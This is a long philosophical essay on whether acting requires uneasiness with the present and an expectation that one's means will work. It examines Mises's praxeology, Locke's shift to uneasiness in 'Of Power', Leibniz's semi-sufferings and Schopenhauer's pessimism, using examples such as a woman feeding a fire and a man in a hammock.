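# Does acting require dissatisfaction with the present and belief that one's means will work?

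## The claim and the distinctions needed to judge it

Ludwig von Mises (1881–1973) was an Austrian economist who tried to build economics on the fact that people act. He called the theory of what follows from that fact praxeology. Near the start of his main work, *Human Action* (1949), he gave three conditions that anyone who acts must meet. The person must be uneasy about how things are, have in mind a state of affairs that would suit her better, and expect that by acting she can remove or at least reduce the uneasiness.

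In *Acting Man*, a chapter that appears in Mises Daily, Mises wrote that "the incentive that impels a man to act is always some uneasiness." In his view, a perfectly content man would have no wishes and would do nothing. A discontented man who saw no way to help himself would do nothing either. He could wish that the sun would break through the clouds, but Mises did not count wishing as acting. Economists, philosophers and theologians have argued over these conditions, especially the first. The same questions arise for animals and for artificial agents, which pursue goals although nobody is sure what they feel, if anything.

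### A log on the fire

A woman is reading in a warm room. The fire is burning well, but it will go out within the hour if nobody feeds it, so she gets up, puts on a log and goes back to her book. She has plainly acted, and she seems to meet two of the conditions easily, since she pictures the room still warm at ten o'clock and expects the log to burn. It is harder to say what she was dissatisfied with. The room is just as she likes it, and if someone had asked her a minute earlier whether anything was wrong, she would have said no.

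Perhaps she was dissatisfied with the cold room she would have had later, though that room does not exist and, because she put the log on the fire, never will. If the thought of it bothered her, she was uneasy after all. But she may have felt no unease and calmly got up because she preferred a warm evening to a cold one. A calm preference is not obviously a kind of dissatisfaction.

Suppose instead that she notices the fire and decides to let it die because she is going to bed. Is that also an action? Or suppose the log is damp and she gives it an even chance of catching. Does she still "expect" it to work? People who disagree about Mises's claim are often answering different versions of these questions.

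### What counts as acting

Action here means behaviour aimed at an end, which excludes reflexes. In Mises's example, a man who has swallowed poison may take an antidote, while his organs resist the poison without any decision of his. Only taking the antidote is an action. Acting in the narrow sense means intervening in what is going on, while the broad sense also includes deliberately leaving things alone.

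Mises used the broad sense, in which an idle man who could interfere and does not is acting as much as a busy one. Callahan, an economist defending Mises in an article for the Mises Institute, gives the example of someone who chooses to stay in bed all day. But Callahan does not count the beginning of a daydream as an action, because people find themselves daydreaming without having chosen to start.

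Philosophers are more hesitant to count omissions as actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out that most of what a person does not do is not an omission. Someone sitting at a desk, for example, is not refraining from swimming the English Channel. A teacher who oversleeps has omitted to teach, but not on purpose. A lecturer who skips the department party to protest salary cuts is a harder case. He is exercising his agency as surely as a colleague who writes to the newspaper, but philosophers disagree about whether skipping the party is an action or only the deliberate absence of one.

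The choice of sense affects the first condition. A woman who looks at the fire, likes it as it is and decides to leave it alone has acted in the broad sense, even though she wanted nothing changed. Either she is a counterexample, or her uneasiness must be about something other than the present, such as the worse fire she would get by meddling. In the narrow sense she has not acted, so she is not a counterexample.

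### Feeling and ranking

Felt dissatisfaction is an unpleasant experience of how things are. Ranked dissatisfaction is only preferring one state to another, which doesn't imply any feeling about the lower-ranked state. A diner who chooses between two desserts she loves ranks one below the other without finding either unpleasant.

A preference, as philosophers and economists use the term, is a person's comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure, so that to prefer X to Y was to get more pleasure from X. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist, argued in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should study only how people rank things. Preference then became the basic notion. Later theorists brought back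 numbers under the old name of utility, but these numbers represent how a person ranks outcomes, including risky ones, and not how much she enjoys them.

Mises wrote after this change, and his wording can be read either way. In a passage reproduced by Econlib, he says that every action springs from the urge to remove "a felt uneasiness", then adds that how people describe that uneasiness physiologically or psychologically doesn't matter to the science of action. He also called his notion of happiness "purely formal". The word "felt" suggests that the woman by the fire must have some sensation of uneasiness, while "formal" suggests that her ranking is enough.

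### Better than what?

Calling a state unsatisfactory means comparing it with something. The baseline is the state one compares with the result of acting. It could be how things are now or how things would be if one did not act.

Callahan had written in a book that people completely satisfied with the present moment have no motive to act. The economist and philosopher David Gordon objected that action instead requires discontent with "what would be the case if one did not act". Callahan answered that foreseen trouble causes unease in the present. The idea of starving next week disturbs him today, so he stockpiles food. He added that no action can alter the present, since even a man who scratches an itch is aiming at a slightly later moment.

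That is true, but it helps Gordon at least as much, since if people can only affect the future, the natural comparison is between two futures. And whether Callahan's answer succeeds depends on what he means by unease. If he means a feeling, he has made a factual claim about everyone who ever stocked a cupboard. If he means a ranking, he and Gordon hardly differ. The woman by the fire comes out differently on each combination:

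| | Baseline: the room now | Baseline: the room if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Felt dissatisfaction | She finds the warm room unpleasant. False. | She finds the prospect of a cold room unpleasant. True of some people, false of others. |
| Ranked dissatisfaction | She ranks the room now below the room after the log has caught. False: it is equally warm. | She ranks a cold room later below a warm room later. True. |

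Only one of the four is certain from the story as told. Mises used both baselines. He describes a man discontented with the state of his affairs, but when he discusses cause and effect, his agent asks how to divert events from the way they would go "in the absence of my interference".

### Desire, intention and degrees of confidence

Philosophers of action explain what people do by citing a few kinds of mental state. A belief represents things as being a certain way, and it is false if they are not. A desire is directed at a way things could be and inclines the person towards it. Donald Davidson, who developed the best-known modern account, held that a desire and a belief about means together explain an action and cause it. For example, Larry's desire for a haircut and his belief that he could get one at the barber's explain why he went there and caused him to go.

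Davidson's pair resembles Mises's second and third conditions without the uneasiness, unless desire itself includes some. On the most widely held theory of desire it does not, because to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. As Pettit (1998) puts the general idea in *Desire*, a desire is identified by what it does, and no particular feeling is needed. On a rival theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Even this theory gives Mises less than he may appear to need, because someone can be disposed to feel displeasure without ever feeling it, as may be true of the woman who always feeds her fire in time.

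An intention adds a commitment beyond desire and belief. Someone can want clean teeth, believe that only a dentist can provide them, and still not set out until she intends to go. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers of action now hold that intentions cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) defends the reduction.

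Mises's third condition is about belief. The efficacy condition, as it will be called from here on, is the claim that an agent must expect its action to help bring about its end. "Expect" can be read in at least four strengths:

1. She is certain that the log will keep the fire going.
2. She thinks it likely.
3. She thinks it possible.
4. She does not know it to be impossible.

A woman who throws the log on without considering whether it will catch can still meet the requirement that she not know it is impossible, because she needs no opinion about the log to meet it. She would need one to believe that its catching is certain, likely or possible.

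Mises allowed that people act without certainty, on regularities that hold in only 70 per cent of cases. He also counted doctors who had used ineffective cancer treatments as acting, so the expectation that one's means will work can be false. But he wrote that a man who sees no causal relation cannot act, which seems to rule out the weakest reading. Callahan points out that the agent must also believe that her action makes a difference, and not merely that the end will come about. If toast were going to reach Gordon's mouth tomorrow whatever he did, he would have no reason to make any.

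Philosophers also disagree about how much belief intention requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports Paul Grice's observation that it is odd to say "I intend to do A, but I might not do it", and several philosophers have concluded that whoever intends to do something believes she will do it. Davidson required only that she not believe it impossible. The two debates overlap but are distinct, since the woman may be sure that she will put the log on and quite unsure that it will burn.

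### Three kinds of "necessarily"

Mises says that nobody can act without uneasiness. Acting without it might be impossible for any of three reasons, and each requires a different kind of counterexample.

The claim that acting requires dissatisfaction might be true by definition. Mises writes that "we call contentment" the state which does not and cannot lead to action. If he is only defining a word, no case can refute the claim. A woman who put a log on the fire would count as not content, whatever she was feeling, because she acted. A critic can still object that the word has lost its ordinary meaning, or that someone has drawn conclusions about feelings that the definition does not support.

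The claim might instead be true because of what the concept of action involves. A theorist can get this wrong, since people had the concept before he theorised about it. Mises thought he was making discoveries of this kind. In an earlier essay, included in the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader Unabridged*, he held that whoever grasps the concept of action also grasps value, price and cost. An imaginary counterexample would be enough to refute a claim of this kind, such as a coherent description of someone who recognisably acts but is uneasy about nothing. Mises restricted which imaginary agents he would consider, however, because he thought the human mind could not know whether other beings act differently. His defenders can also answer that the behaviour described is not really action, but they then need to give a reason that doesn't just repeat the definition.

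The claim might instead be a law of psychology, about how human or animal motivation works. An imaginary agent could not then serve as a counterexample, so a critic would need a real person or animal that acts without discomfort. One clear case would refute the claim that action always requires discomfort, but not a weaker generalisation, such as that it usually does. The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes a weaker claim of this kind in *Pleasure and Desire*, where he gives pleasure and displeasure a "near-ubiquitous" role in decisions.

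A conceptual truth can also involve a cause. A. I. Melden argued in 1961 that desires and intentions cannot cause the actions they explain, because they are logically tied to those actions and a cause must be logically independent of its effect. Davidson showed that this was a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action illustrates the point with sunburn: nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are separate. So someone can hold that uneasiness is part of the concept of action and also that it causes people to act, and a laboratory finding could count against the causal claim without affecting the conceptual one.

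### The main positions

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher whom Mises cites in a footnote to the word "uneasiness", made the psychological claim that a felt uneasiness moves people to every voluntary action. Mises instead held that his three conditions are part of the concept of action. A weaker view, close to Gordon's, is that an agent need only prefer what will happen if she acts to what will happen if she does not. Others deny that action requires any lack at all, and point to play or to work done for its own sake.

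The strictest version of the efficacy requirement is that an agent must believe she will succeed. A weaker version is that she must think success is possible, and the weakest is that she must not think it impossible. Someone who denies that action requires uneasiness can still accept any of these versions.

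## Locke's view that felt uneasiness causes every action

Locke gave two accounts of what moves people to act, both in the chapter "Of Power" in Book II of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. In the first edition (1689), he held that the will is determined by the greater good or, in his more careful statements, by whatever appears to the person to be the greater good. By "good" he meant pleasure and whatever brings it. From the second edition (1694) onwards, he held that the will is determined by a present uneasiness, ordinarily the most pressing one.

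Locke's claim that uneasiness "determines" the will could mean that uneasiness causes people to will as they do, or that getting rid of it is their goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* argues that Locke meant something close to the causal sense, because he repeatedly describes uneasiness as driving, pushing and spurring people.

### Why he changed his mind

Part of the pressure came from Locke's friend William Molyneux, whom he asked in 1692 to comment on the first edition. Locke accepted Molyneux's complaint that he had made all sins come from the understanding and none from a depraved will. If people always will what looks best to them, a sinner has merely made a mistake, and Molyneux thought it harsh to damn a man "because he understands no better than he does".

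In a recapitulation near the end of the chapter, Locke (*An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*) gave a more puzzling explanation. He said that on rereading he had found a small slip, one "seemingly indifferent word" in place of another, and that correcting it had led him to the new view. Walsh (2010), in *'Things' for 'Actions'*, identifies the words as "things" and "actions". Molyneux claimed to see the mistake plainly, but modern commentators have struggled with it. The correction may have mattered because people can desire all sorts of things but can will only their own actions, and the new theory depends on distinguishing desire from will.

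Glauser (2003) points out in *Thinking and Willing in Locke's Theory of Human Freedom* that the revision also let Locke explain weakness of will, which he had not recognised in the first edition. If the will always followed the apparent greater good, nobody could choose the worse course while seeing that it was worse, but Locke came to think that people do this constantly.

### The argument of sections 29 to 35

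In the later version of the chapter, which IntraText reproduces, Locke says just before his argument starts that he will use "action" broadly, so that sitting still counts as an action when someone has proposed a walk.

In section 29 Locke asks what determines the will. He answers that the mind does, then asks what moves the mind in a particular case. He says people continue in a state or an action because they are satisfied with it, while "the motive to change is always some uneasiness".

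He then separates willing from desiring (section 30). A man whom Locke cannot refuse might make him argue a case to someone else while Locke hopes to fail. Locke then wills the speaking but desires that it not work. A man with gout might long to be rid of the pain in his feet, yet he wills no step towards a cure because he fears it would drive the disease into a more vital organ. So some desires do not lead to action, and Locke has to say which ones do.

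Locke answers in section 31 that the will follows "the most pressing" uneasiness a man is under, not the greater good in view. Uneasiness covers all bodily pain and all disquiet of mind, and desire is uneasiness at lacking an absent good. Anyone in pain wants relief in proportion to the pain, but a person can think about an absent good and admit that it is good without minding its absence. Locke supports the claim that desire is itself uneasy by appealing in section 32 to what everyone finds on looking inward. He also cites the proverb that hope deferred makes the heart sick, and the biblical cry "Give me children, or I die".

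In section 33 Locke states his general thesis that good and evil work on the mind, but the uneasiness of desire is what immediately determines the will "to every voluntary action". In section 34 he supports this with the case of a perfectly contented man, who has nothing left to will except to stay as he is. He also argues that God gave people hunger, thirst and other natural desires to keep them alive and make them reproduce, and that the discomfort would have been unnecessary if merely contemplating those ends had been enough to make people act.

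Locke's best-known examples are in section 35. A man may agree that plenty is better than poverty and still do nothing about his poverty, as long as it doesn't trouble him. A drunkard sees that he is losing his health and his estate, and perhaps the joys of heaven. Between bouts he resolves to stop, but at his usual drinking hour he misses his companions and his wine, and he goes to the tavern. He still sees the greater good, but at that hour the lack of wine makes him uneasy and the lack of that good does not.

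Locke gives two reasons why uneasiness should have this power. One is that a little pain spoils any pleasure, so removing pain is always the first step towards happiness. The other is that uneasiness is present in the mind, whereas something absent cannot act there. He also argues that the greater good in view is not what moves people. If it were, anyone who thought heaven even possible would pursue it without pause, because an infinite good outweighs every other prospect, and people plainly don't do this.

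The argument from absence is weaker than it looks. Next year's harvest cannot get a farmer out of bed this morning, but his present thought of it could. Locke considers this objection and replies that such an idea is an object of "bare unactive speculation" until it raises a desire. Even if he is right, the harvest's absence shows only that some present state of mind must move the farmer, not that the state must be unpleasant.

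The drunkard's case also supports less than Locke wants. It refutes the first edition's view that seeing the greater good is enough to produce action, but it does not show that only discomfort can supply what is missing. If a desire is only a disposition to act, the drunkard wants the wine more than his health at that hour, however the wanting feels. Locke's evidence that desire hurts also comes from people whose desires are unusually strong, such as those who are thirsty, in love or longing for a child. He offers much less evidence about someone who goes to the kitchen for an apple. He admits that people spend much of their lives on "indifferent and visibly trifling actions", and explains this by saying that a moderate amount of good contents them once their uneasiness has gone. But if uneasiness causes every action, it is hard to see what moves them to the trifling ones after it has gone.

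### Continuing and changing

Locke's formula in section 29 covers both continuing an action and changing it, but he gives uneasiness a role only in change. In his recapitulation, he likewise says that uneasiness determines the will "to any change of operation". But in section 33 he had said that it determines the will to "every voluntary action", which is inconsistent with that restriction. His own example of a man out walking shows the inconsistency. When somebody suggests that the man stop, he must will either to stop or to go on. If he goes on because he is enjoying the walk, he has willed something out of satisfaction alone.

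A few pages later Locke seems to withdraw the exception. Even in joy, he writes, "the desire to continue it, and fear to lose it" sustain the action on which the enjoyment depends. People look beyond the present moment, and their desires extend to what they foresee. On this account, the walker is a little uneasy about the walk ending. The passages are consistent if satisfaction is enough to keep someone acting while nothing threatens the enjoyment, and fear takes over when something does, but Locke never says so.

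The woman who puts a log on her fire is harder to classify, because Locke speaks of continuing in the same "state or action" as if the two went together. She wants the room to stay in the same state, but she has to do something new to keep it that way. Under Locke's rule for changes of action she must be uneasy, and the only uneasiness he can attribute to her is fear of losing the warmth. He thereby concedes that someone can be wholly satisfied with how things are and still act, because her uneasiness is about what would happen if she did nothing. But he still requires her to feel it, and he doesn't account for a person who foresees a cold room and gets up without any fear.

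Plato addressed the same difficulty some two thousand years earlier. In the *Symposium*, Socrates gets the poet Agathon to agree that whoever desires something lacks it, so a strong man would not want to be strong, or a healthy man healthy. Socrates then raises the objection that healthy people do say they want health. He answers that they want to be healthy in the future as well, and they do not have that future health yet.

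The answer preserves the principle by making it very easy to satisfy. Nobody possesses the future, so in this sense everyone lacks even what they are certain to keep, and that lack need not bother them. Locke's version is a stronger claim, because a person may not feel the fear he describes.

Later in the dialogue, Socrates reports the priestess Diotima's teaching that no god pursues wisdom, since the gods are already wise. Locke also supposed that there are superior beings who enjoy perfect happiness, but he judged that they still make choices and are more steadily determined in their choice of good than people are. If they choose without any uneasiness, then uneasiness is a fact about how human beings work and not, as Mises later held, part of the concept of choosing.

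### Holding a desire back

Locke also makes a large qualification in the second edition. The most pressing uneasiness determines the will "for the most part, but not always", because people can usually suspend a desire, examine its object and weigh it against others before they act. Locke needed this power to finish his answer to Molyneux. Nobody chooses which discomforts to have, so punishing people for acting on them would be no fairer than punishing them for acting on ignorance. But it is fair to hold people responsible for rushing ahead when they could have stopped to think.

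Scholars disagree about what role the power to suspend and examine desires plays in Locke's account of liberty. In *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay*, Leisinger describes a standard interpretation on which liberty is only the ability to do or not do a thing as one wills. A kleptomaniac with an irresistible urge could then steal a necklace freely, if he would have left it alone had he willed to. Leisinger rejects this reading and concludes that liberty requires the power to suspend and examine desires. He cites a passage in which Locke says that people would not be free if anything but their own last judgment determined them.

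The harder question for the claim about uneasiness is what moves someone to suspend a desire. Suspending a desire is apparently voluntary, and on Glauser's reading a desire causes every volition, so the decision to stop and think would need its own uneasiness. Locke may have an answer, since he says that a general desire for happiness operates "constantly and invariably", and a person could hold back from the tavern out of worry about her happiness as a whole.

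Viljanen (2024), in *Locke on Freedom, Moral Agency, and the Space of Reasons*, places deliberation itself outside the chain of causes. On his reading, Locke's agent weighs reasons, reaches a judgment and then, if necessary, works on herself until the judgment makes her uneasy. Viljanen imagines fretting over an unfinished conference talk when a neighbour rings to suggest beer and a game on television. Going would relieve the stress, but he remembers the hangover after the last game, pictures having another on the day of the talk, feels a touch of panic and declines.

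So even the reading that gives reason the largest role keeps uneasiness as the last step before the will. In the example, though, he feels the panic because he has already seen that going would turn out badly. When feeling follows judgment this promptly, perhaps the judgment could have moved the will by itself. Locke would presumably point to the drunkard, who judges correctly and stays unmoved. The drunkard's case is a good reason to think that people often need the feeling, but it does not show that they always do.

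### Leibniz's reply

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke chapter by chapter in a dialogue, *New Essays on Human Understanding* (2005, in Jonathan Bennett's modernised English). He had it ready in 1704 but held it back because Locke died that year. In the dialogue, one character presents Locke's theory of uneasiness and another gives Leibniz's response. Leibniz had read Locke in French, where the translator used *inquiétude*, or disquiet, for "uneasiness" and apologised that the match was inexact. Leibniz thought the French word described the facts better. He said that uneasiness, if it means actual suffering, is not what usually drives people.

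Leibniz's alternative rests on perceptions too small to notice. Roinila, in *Leibniz on Hope*, recalls his comparison with the roar of the sea, which is the sound of all the separate waves put together. Leibniz thought that desire similarly contains tiny elements, which he called semi-sufferings. They would amount to suffering if they were amplified enough, but they are not yet suffering, because suffering by its nature is something a person notices. A healthy appetite, for example, leads someone to eat without causing pain, and it turns into hunger only when the disturbance in the stomach grows strong enough to cause discomfort.

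Leibniz thought these small promptings never stop. He liked that the German word for the balance of a clock, *Unruhe*, also means disquiet, because he thought the body too is always making slight efforts to return to its best state. The promptings determine which way a person turns at the end of a lane when she has no reason to prefer left or right. Each small success in overcoming them gives a semi-pleasure, and enough of these add up to a real pleasure. Disquiet is therefore compatible with happiness. Leibniz even called it essential to the happiness of created beings, because that happiness consists in continual progress towards greater goods, and complete attainment would leave them "insensate and stupefied".

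Leibniz also kept the old principle that the will pursues the greatest good a person can detect. He thought the drunkard's thoughts about health and heaven are "blind". The drunkard runs through the words as people run through algebra, without picturing what the symbols stand for, so a vivid thirst easily outweighs them. Leibniz adds that many people who profess to believe in heaven secretly doubt it or have forgotten why they believed. This is a fair answer to Locke's argument that a possible heaven would hold everyone's attention if the principle were true. It works less well for a drunkard who vividly pictures his ruin and drinks anyway.

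Leibniz also denied that the most pressing uneasiness must determine what a person does, because several weaker inclinations can together outweigh it. In his view, suspending a desire also results from competing inclinations, since a person can hold back only if she already has a contrary inclination or has trained her mind beforehand to turn to other things.

Leibniz replaces Locke's claim with a different one, that some restlessness in the person lies behind every action, including the calm ones. Locke meant a discomfort that people feel, and he asked his readers to check for it by observing themselves. Roinila notes that Locke also thought the idea of an unconscious pain absurd. Leibniz defines semi-sufferings as too small to notice, so nobody can check for them by introspection. On his view, the woman by the fire can get up without feeling any discomfort, and some restlessness still lies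 behind her action.

That makes the new claim much harder to refute, and correspondingly harder to support. The step from appetite to hunger makes it plausible that some comfortable desires are faint versions of uncomfortable ones. To extend this to every desire, Leibniz relies on his general view that no mind or body is ever completely at rest. Even if that view is right, constant activity is not obviously a form of dissatisfaction. A clock's balance is always moving, and nothing is wrong with the clock. (Whether relief from discomfort is what actually drives people and animals is now a matter for experiments.)

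### Schopenhauer's extreme

By contrast, Arthur Schopenhauer wrote in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818) that all willing springs from lack, and therefore from suffering. He held that pleasure is only the end of some pain. Satisfying a wish brings brief relief before another wish replaces it, and he compared satisfaction to the alms that keep a beggar alive today so that his misery can go on tomorrow. People who run out of things to want become bored instead of content, and Schopenhauer thought boredom was nearly as bad. In his view, life therefore swings between pain and boredom.

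Locke had accepted part of this, since he held that people are in pain for an absent good exactly as much as they desire it. But he did not share Schopenhauer's conclusion. He thought people can leave most absent goods undesired, and that they would otherwise be infinitely miserable, because there is no end to the goods they lack. He also counted pleasure as something positive, and believed that a series of ordinary enjoyments could make a person happy.

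Schopenhauer's pessimism depends on the assumption that people suffer from whatever they lack, and Leibniz's example of appetite counts against it. Someone walking home to a dinner she is looking forward to doesn't have the dinner yet, but she may enjoy the walk more because she is anticipating it. To call her state suffering, Schopenhauer would have to discount what she would say about it.

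## Mises's view that the conditions belong to the concept of action

Locke asked his readers to look inward and notice what moved them. Mises thought instead that anyone who understands what acting is can work out that a perfectly contented person would not act. If he was right, no discovery about people's feelings could count against his claim, because it is about the concept of action.

### From purpose to dissatisfaction

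Mises gave an early version of the argument in *Epistemological Problems of Economics*, a book of essays he published in German in 1933. In the extract the Mises Institute reprints, he says that action requires dissatisfaction and the possibility of relieving it by acting, and that the concept of action implies no further condition. Economists also rely on facts they know from experience, such as that people grow old. Mises saw no contradiction in the idea of people who act and never age, but he did see one in the idea of someone who acts while satisfied in every respect.

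By 1949 Mises had made the image of a better state a separate condition and replaced the "possibility" of relief with the expectation of it. The second change was an improvement because it fits people whose means cannot work, such as the doctors who used ineffective cancer treatments. In *Human Action*, Mises (1949) adds the example of a peasant who performs magical rites to get a rich crop.

Mises did not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

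1. To act is to behave purposefully, which means aiming at an end.
2. Whoever aims at an end prefers attaining it to not attaining it.
3. Someone who is content with everything prefers nothing to what she has, so she has no end to aim at and no reason to interfere.
4. Preferring is not enough for acting, because it may be mere wishing. To act, a person must take something to be a means, and she cannot do that if she thinks it will make no difference.
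5. So whoever acts is dissatisfied with something and expects her action to help.

It is very hard to invent a counterexample to this view, because it would have to be recognisably an action and yet have no point for the person doing it. Suppose a man crosses the room and opens a window. He says that he didn't want air, that nothing outside interested him, and that he would have been just as happy with the window shut. Perhaps he wanted to stretch his legs, in which case he had an end. If he had no end of any kind, what he did begins to look like a tic rather than an action.

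That is good evidence that acting requires wanting something. Whether wanting something is a kind of dissatisfaction is a further question, which the third step passes over quickly. Oliva Córdoba (2017), in *Uneasiness and Scarcity*, makes this part of the argument explicit. He was answering the philosopher Barry Smith, who had accused Mises of smuggling extra notions, uneasiness among them, into a theory that was supposed to rest on the concept of action alone. Oliva Córdoba replies with a formal proof from two premises:

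- Whoever is satisfied wants nothing.
- Whoever acts does something, believes something and wants something.

The first premise is that a satisfied person wants nothing. The second implies that a person who wants nothing does not act. So a satisfied person does not act. If S stands for "is satisfied", W for "wants something" and A for "acts", the premises are S → ¬W and A → W, and the conclusion is S → ¬A.

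The proof is valid, and its second premise is close to Davidson's account of action. The rest of the argument depends on the first premise. Oliva Córdoba supports it by arguing that a person in perfect satisfaction could not still want something, which he thinks is plain. But the woman who feeds her fire is satisfied with the room and wants it to stay warm. A defender can reply that she isn't completely satisfied, because she wants something. "Completely satisfied" then means "wanting nothing", and the theorem is that people who want nothing do not act, which Davidson could have accepted without using the word "uneasiness".

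### Ascetics, altruists and a man who takes the long way round

Mises put no restriction on what a person might be uneasy about, so he did not regard ascetics and martyrs as exceptions, even though they seem to act against their own satisfaction. In the chapter in Mises Daily, he says that other people's troubles make some men at least as uneasy as their own wants do. He thinks the existence of ascetics shows only that pursuing comfort is a choice. He calls the statement that man's sole aim is happiness a tautology, because it implies nothing about where people expect to find happiness.

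Mises calls the claim formal because it describes the structure of every action without specifying the content, so an economist can apply the same theory of choice to a miser and a saint. This formality also lets him set psychology aside. Psychologists study the inner events that lead to an action, whereas praxeology begins with the action, whatever led to it. He even counts a neurotic's seemingly senseless behaviour as action, because the neurotic too is aiming at something.

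One of the 1933 essays gives a more everyday example. A man walking from A to B takes a longer route because it is shadier, passes a place he wants to see, or is simply the one he likes. An onlooker who thinks only about distance calls this a detour. Mises says it was not a detour for the walker, who took the route that promised him the most satisfaction.

But Mises does not keep to the formal meaning. He writes in the same essays that "in the strict sense, the end is always the removal of a dissatisfaction", and that heating a room is an end only in a looser sense, because it serves to remove the feeling of cold. This is a much stronger claim, and it looks false. Suppose a mother is worried about her child's fever. She could give the child medicine, or take a pill that stops her worrying and leaves the fever as it is. If her end were strictly to remove her own dissatisfaction, the pill would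 do just as well. Nearly every parent would choose the medicine, because they want the child to get better.

The formal reading gives the right answer here, since the mother prefers her child healthy rather than sick and only the medicine will bring that about. But on that reading, "removing her dissatisfaction" is just another way of describing the child's recovery, not a separate goal behind the one she would mention if asked.

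### Denying that people act

Mises also thought that nobody can coherently deny his theory's starting point, that people act. Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026), in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, attribute to him the argument that any attempt to deny this is itself an act. In the second chapter of *Human Action*, he similarly argues that people must already use the basic relations of logic when they try to prove them. He adds that anyone who tries to inform or convince others relies on a structure of thought and action common to all human beings. The Mises Institute's *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* describes the starting point as a self-evident proposition present in every human mind, not an axiom that someone chose.

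The argument works against someone who claims that nobody ever does anything on purpose, because arguing for that claim is itself a purposeful act. But that act shows only that one person acted on one occasion. *Praxeology* (2025), an article in *Philosophy of the Social Sciences* that attacks Mises's method at length, raises this objection, noting that a person can argue purposefully against the axiom without presupposing that everything people do is purposeful.

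Mises can accept this, since he excluded reflexes from the start. The bigger difficulty is that the self-refutation argument doesn't establish his three conditions. Suppose the speaker says instead, "I am acting now, and nothing about my situation dissatisfies me." Her speaking shows that she has an aim, perhaps to be believed, but it doesn't show that she is dissatisfied, and she hasn't contradicted herself. To find a contradiction, one would have to show that having an aim implies being dissatisfied, and the self-refutation argument doesn't support that step.

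It does somewhat better with the efficacy condition. If the speaker announces that her words can have no effect, not even being heard, it is hard to see what she is trying to do by speaking.

The 2025 article adds a second objection, that arguing does not require acting because an artificial intelligence with no purposes of its own could write a refutation of the axiom. Even if existing systems have no purposes, this helps the critic very little. It would show only that the text of a refutation can be produced without an act. A person who then read it out to persuade a seminar would still be acting.

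### The contented man who leaves things alone

Mises's rule that a person acts even when he refrains from interfering conflicts with his rule that a perfectly contented man would not act.

Suppose a man lying in a hammock considers dragging it into the sun, but decides that he is comfortable where he is and stays. By the first rule he has acted, because he could have interfered and chose not to, but by the second he has not, because he is content.

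Mises could deny that there are such men. In the 1933 essays, he attributes perfect satisfaction to a perfect being. He thought that nobody could conceive of such a being and that it would not act, a conclusion he later used against theologians. Perhaps every human being is uneasy about something, and the man in the hammock is uneasy about his unfinished tax return. But Mises says that uneasiness is the incentive to act, and worry about a tax return is not an incentive to stay in the shade. The claim that everyone always has some worry is also an ordinary factual claim, which does not follow from the concept of action.

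Another reply is that the man was not acting because he was not choosing. Callahan argues this way in his article for the Mises Institute, using the example of a daydreamer, who is conscious but not choosing, and whose thoughts drift without a goal or unease. So a contented person can be awake without acting.

That seems right about daydreams, and it describes a state that Mises's contented man could be in. But it doesn't cover the man in the hammock, who considered moving and decided against it. Callahan himself says that a person who notices she is daydreaming can choose to continue. If she continues because the daydream is pleasant, she has chosen out of contentment, and the problem remains. Callahan's reply also narrows Mises's rule. In 1933 Mises counted even negligence as action if the person could have chosen another course, whether or not she thought about it.

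A third possibility is to take "act" in the narrow sense when Mises writes about contentment. He says the contented man has no incentive "to change things", which is naturally read as meaning that he will not intervene. This reading removes the conflict, as it did for the woman who left her fire alone. But Mises presents his conditions as the general conditions of human action, and his economics requires them to cover abstaining. He says that refraining from consuming something is as much an action as consuming it, and a theory of saving has to be about people who refrain.

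The last repair is to make the uneasiness about the alternative to what a person does, rather than about his present state. The man in the hammock ranks lying in the sun below lying in the shade, so he would be dissatisfied if he moved. This keeps everything Mises says about omissions, applies equally to people who intervene, and fits Gordon's proposal that what matters is how things would go otherwise. But it makes Mises's sentence about the contented man false as he wrote it, because a man perfectly content with his present state does act whenever he decides to leave it alone.

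### Whether the claim says anything

If "uneasiness" covers a man's low opinion of a sunny spot that he never moved to, one may wonder what it excludes. Suppose a woman takes the stairs instead of the lift. On the formal reading, she was uneasy about taking the lift, and would have been uneasy about taking the stairs if she had chosen the lift. The claim fits any choice anyone could describe, so someone who hears that she was uneasy learns only that she chose the stairs, not whether she wanted exercise, feared getting stuck or disliked the people waiting.

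If uneasiness is a feeling, the claim implies that she felt some discomfort before she set off and that it moved her. She may have felt none, in which case the claim is false. So the claim is either safe from counterexamples or informative about motives, depending on what "uneasiness" means, and a defender cannot have both under a single meaning.

The 2025 article accuses Mises of doing that. He says his field is action, not the psychological events behind it, but shortly afterwards he describes an agent who is eager for something better, imagines it and expects to get it. The critics argue that these descriptions are psychological, so he must either admit that he has made a testable claim about the mind or give up the content the descriptions supply. They compare the definitional version to defending the statement "dogs are green" by defining a dog as anything green, which makes the statement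 true without changing the color of any actual dog.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Mises's definition of action is close to the ordinary meaning of the word, while the definition of "dog" is absurd. The accusation of shifting between meanings is harder to answer. In the passage where he insists that pain and pleasure are formal notions, Mises also says that action aims to make people "feel happier". He sometimes applies "human" as strictly as "action", writing that people who can never act are "practically not human" and that a newborn child is not yet an acting being. These exclusions leave no human being who could be a counterexample.

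The article's other main objection is weaker against this claim. It rests on research on habits, automatic responses and goals that people pursue without being aware of them. These findings count against the statement that people always know what they are aiming at, but they do not show that people act without uneasiness, since a person could be uneasy while unaware of her goal. Mises had also already allowed that someone driven to murder by an unconscious urge is acting. That fits badly with his definition of action as conscious behaviour, and the critics are right to ask how he distinguishes such a murderer from a man whose knee jerks.

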